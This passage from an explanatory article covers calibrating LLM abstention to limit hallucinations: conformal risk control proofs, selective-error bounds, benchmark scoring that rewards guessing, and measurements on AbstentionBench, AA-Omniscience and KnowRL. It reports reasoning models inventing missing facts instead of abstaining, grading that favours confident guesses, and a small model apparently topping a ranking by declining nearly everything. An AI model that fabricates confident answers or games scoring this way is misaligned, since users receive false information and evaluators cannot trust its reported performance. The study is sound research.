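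Modern networks use far more context but still produce plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations. Developers can make a model abstain by setting a threshold on a measure of its confidence, or train it to say it doesn't know. Calibrating the threshold on labelled questions gives a proven bound on errors, even if no network in the class is exactly right.

### Calibrating the threshold

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, use a method called conformal risk control. It has three steps:

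1. The model answers a question, then answers it ten more times with some randomness. The confidence score is the number of extra answers that agree with the first. The model itself judges whether two answers agree.
2. The designer computes this score for n questions with known answers and checks which of the model's answers are wrong.
3. The designer picks the lowest threshold for which (wrong answers at or above the threshold + 1) / (n + 1) is at most α, the error rate to be allowed. The model abstains whenever the score is below the threshold.

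For example, let α be 10% and n be 19. The threshold may keep at most one wrong answer, since (1 + 1)/20 is exactly 10%. Suppose the model gets 14 questions right and five wrong, with the wrong answers scoring 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8. The threshold is then 5. If 12 of the right answers score at least 5, the model answers 13 of the 19 questions.

The probability that the model answers a new question wrongly is now at most 10%. Suppose the new question is added to the other 19, and consider a hypothetical threshold, the lowest that keeps at most two wrong answers among all 20. Computing it would require knowing the new answer, but it does not depend on which of the 20 questions is the new one. The designer's threshold keeps at most one wrong answer among the 19, and so at most two among the 20, which means it cannot be lower than the hypothetical threshold. If the model answers the new question wrongly,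 that answer is therefore one of the at most two wrong answers that the hypothetical threshold keeps.

The last step requires the questions to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 is equally likely, as it is when they are drawn independently from one distribution. The new question is then equally likely to be any of the 20, so the probability that it is one of those two is at most 2/20. The proof assumes nothing else about the model, so it holds even if the model answers at random.

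### What a poor score costs

The bound also holds for any score constructed without using the calibration questions. Suppose the same five wrong answers had scores of 2, 4, 6, 9 and 10. The threshold would have to be 10, and the model would answer only the few questions on which all its extra answers agree. The limit on errors would still be 10%, but coverage would be much lower.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues measured this cost with Google's Gemini Pro on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person could have visited some place. They used 3,200 calibration questions and a target of 10%. With a variant of the agreement score, the model gave wrong answers to 8.2% of test questions and abstained on 11.7%. When the score was instead the log-probability that the model assigned to its answer, the error rate was almost the same, 8.4%, but the model abstained on 21.9%. Log-probabilities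 are a poor guide for long answers, and on short trivia questions the two scores did about equally well. (A program judged which answers were wrong on Temporal Sequences, and by the paper's own estimate the true error rates could be up to five percentage points higher.)

Agreement between answers cannot reveal an error that the model repeats every time. Distance from the boundary also fails to reveal errors in the drug example, because h_4 is wrong on the doses farthest above its boundary. If that distance is the score and α is 10%, any threshold that allows an answer also allows the wrong answer on dose 8, which makes up 12.5% of inputs. Calibration on enough examples therefore makes the learner abstain on everything.

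The learner answers on doses 1 and 2 when the score is the disbelief index of Wiener and El-Yaniv. It answers on doses 1 to 6 and makes no errors when the score is how often h_4 was right about each dose in a separate set of examples. Calibration measures how often h_4 fails, but the learner needs the score to identify the doses on which it fails.

### An average, and only for similar questions

The guarantee limits only the average error rate over all questions, so the errors can be concentrated in one kind of question. If α is 10% and one question in twenty is about drug doses, the model could get every drug-dose question wrong and stay within the limit.

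The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give an upper bound on the error rate for the particular threshold chosen. For a target of 10% and a confidence level of 95%, the bound is about 21% with 100 calibration questions and about 12% with 3,200.

If later questions come from a different source, they are not exchangeable with the calibration questions, and the guarantee no longer holds. A user who asks only questions that the model gets wrong with high confidence can push the error rate to 100%. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another on which the model's error rate without abstention exceeded the target. With the thresholds applied, the error rate still exceeded the target in 14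 of 16 such transfers. Thresholds that adapt after each answer failed just as often. However, the update rule as printed lowers the threshold after an error, which makes the model answer more, so this result is weak evidence about adaptive thresholds in general.

### Errors among the answers given

The bound so far limits the error rate over all questions, including those the model declines. A user who receives an answer may care more about the error rate among answers, which can be much higher. In the drug example with distance from the boundary as the score, raising α to 15% makes the learner answer only on dose 8. It is then wrong on 12.5% of all inputs, which is within the bound, but on 100% of those it answers.

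Limiting the error rate among answers requires more abstention. Let μ be the error rate when the model answers everything, and let p be its coverage with abstention. At most a share αp of all questions may then get wrong answers, and at best all the questions it declines are ones it would have got wrong. So μ is at most αp + (1 − p), which means that the model must abstain on at least a fraction

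(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of questions. For μ = 40% and α = 10%, the two kinds of bound require the following:

| Bound | Abstention with a perfect score | Abstention with a useless score |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% of all questions answered wrongly | 30% | 75% |
| At most 10% of answers wrong | 33% | 100% |

With a useless score, one unrelated to whether the answer is right, the error rate among answers stays at 40% however few questions the model answers, so Kotte concludes that only complete abstention is valid. The formula also shows early on when a target is out of reach. On NQ Open, a set of factual questions, five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters had an average error rate of 80%. To reduce the error rate among answers to 10%, they would have to abstain on at least 78% of questions.

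The simple proof also fails for this target. It relies on the number of wrong answers never increasing as the threshold rises, but a higher threshold also removes right answers, which can raise the error rate among those that remain. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample to an earlier rule called LEC, which picks the most permissive threshold for which the number of wrong answers plus one is at most α times the number of answers.

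A score unrelated to correctness gives another counterexample. Suppose the model is wrong on 30% of questions and α is 10%. If the ten calibration answers with the highest scores all happen to be right (probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%), the rule finds an acceptable threshold. The model then answers some new questions and gets 30% of them wrong. In all other cases it either abstains completely or has the same error rate, so 30% of its answers are wrong overall.

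Wang and colleagues fix the rule by starting from a stricter threshold, already shown to be safe on separate data, and relaxing it only slightly. Suppose α is 10% and the stricter threshold lets the model answer half of all questions with an error rate of 6%. With 1,000 calibration questions, their formula lets the threshold move past at most 20 more of them, which raises coverage from about 50% to at most about 52%.

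Other methods require a statistical upper bound on the error rate among answers to be below α. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes one such method, COIN, but studies a guarantee that is easier to obtain and holds only asymptotically. Kotte tested three such upper bounds on 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target error rate (up to 20%). The best bound yielded an acceptable threshold in only 80 cases, mainly because the models were wrong too often to begin with.

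### Why grading rewards guessing

A threshold is applied from outside the model, but whether a model says "I don't know" without one depends on its training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages abstention. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so it is never worse than abstaining. A model that guesses the birthdays of 365 strangers can expect to get one right and 364 wrong, which still scores higher than admitting ignorance every time. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way, and the tenth might give partial credit for "I don't know".

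They propose that each question state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. The expected score of an answer is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. This is Chow's rule with an abstention price of 1 − t, on a different scale. Some school examinations have used similar penalties.

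Two parts of the proposal are less familiar. First, each question would state the penalty. Otherwise, a model that abstains often and one that rarely does would each be best under some unstated penalty, and nobody could say which was better. Second, the penalties would apply to the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on, because separate hallucination tests would have little influence if other benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

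Such scoring encourages abstention but does not limit a model's errors. A model that is 95% confident but right only 60% of the time will still answer when t is 0.9 and lose three points per question on average. The argument about grading is also theoretical, since the paper does not train a model under the new rule to see whether it hallucinates less.

### Questions without an answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. Many of the questions should not be answered directly, for example because they rest on a false premise or leave out a necessary fact. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, the paper takes ordinary problems and deletes the information needed to solve them.

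The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. Expressing uncertainty or pointing out a problem with the question counts as abstaining. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human annotators in 88% of cases. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on medical questions that left out the patient's details. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well.

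Training models to reason step by step made them abstain less. Two reasoning models had, on average, 24% lower abstention recall than the ordinary models from which they were built. They did better on problems that had an answer, but they often invented the missing information in problems that had none. When one of them, s1.1, had more room to reason, its accuracy rose while its recall stayed the same or fell.

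The written reasoning often expressed doubt, even when the final answer did not. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem can be solved, but that the models fail to abstain when it cannot. An instruction describing when to abstain raised recall for both kinds of model. The 24% figure may not apply to current models, because it comes from only two pairs of models and all the models in the study date from early 2025 or before.

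### Factual questions and current models

More recent measurements use questions that do have answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and a model's score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. The best model in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, so it was wrong almost as often as it was right. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. On this version, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46.

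The published scores allow a rough estimate of how often each model declines. The table also includes an earlier result for Claude Mythos Preview on Anthropic's internal test 100Q-Hard, reported in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to that model's system card. That test uses different questions, so its row is not comparable with the other two.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Wrong among full answers |
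|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (100Q-Hard) | 60% | 27% | 13% | 31% |

Fable 5.1 knows more of the answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon declines far more often and makes about a fifth as many errors. Which is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If both models kept their answers the same, their scores would be:

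| Penalty | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 |

A model told about a higher penalty might decline to answer more often, so the lower rows show how each model performs with its current behaviour, rather than the best it could do.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions when it has no access to sources. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

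A low hallucination rate can mean little by itself. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, including abstentions. An earlier version of its ranking listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, as the best, with a rate of 1%. A model that small can answer few questions correctly, so it probably declined nearly all of them.

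### Training a model to judge its own limits

*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to make a model more consistent in judging which tasks it can do. The model generates tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible, then judges each one eight times. The reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority, so training needs no human labels. Filters remove tasks that are too similar to earlier ones or contain obvious keywords, because the models had started to produce tasks that made agreement easy.

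Kale and Dhami report relative gains in accuracy of up to 28%. Accuracy is how often a model's later judgement of a task matches the one it had in mind when it invented the task. It rose from 33.6% to 43.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 39.2% to 48.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B. A model can be consistent and still wrong, since one that confidently misjudged every task would receive the full reward.

An outside test used 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 56.1% to 63.1% for Llama and from 62.2% to 68.3% for Qwen. If the score treats "unanswerable" as the class to detect, a model that called every question unanswerable would get 66.7%, above the trained Llama and slightly below the trained Qwen. Kale and Dhami do not report how often either model abstained or answered wrongly, so the gains could come with fewer errors, lower coverage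 or both.
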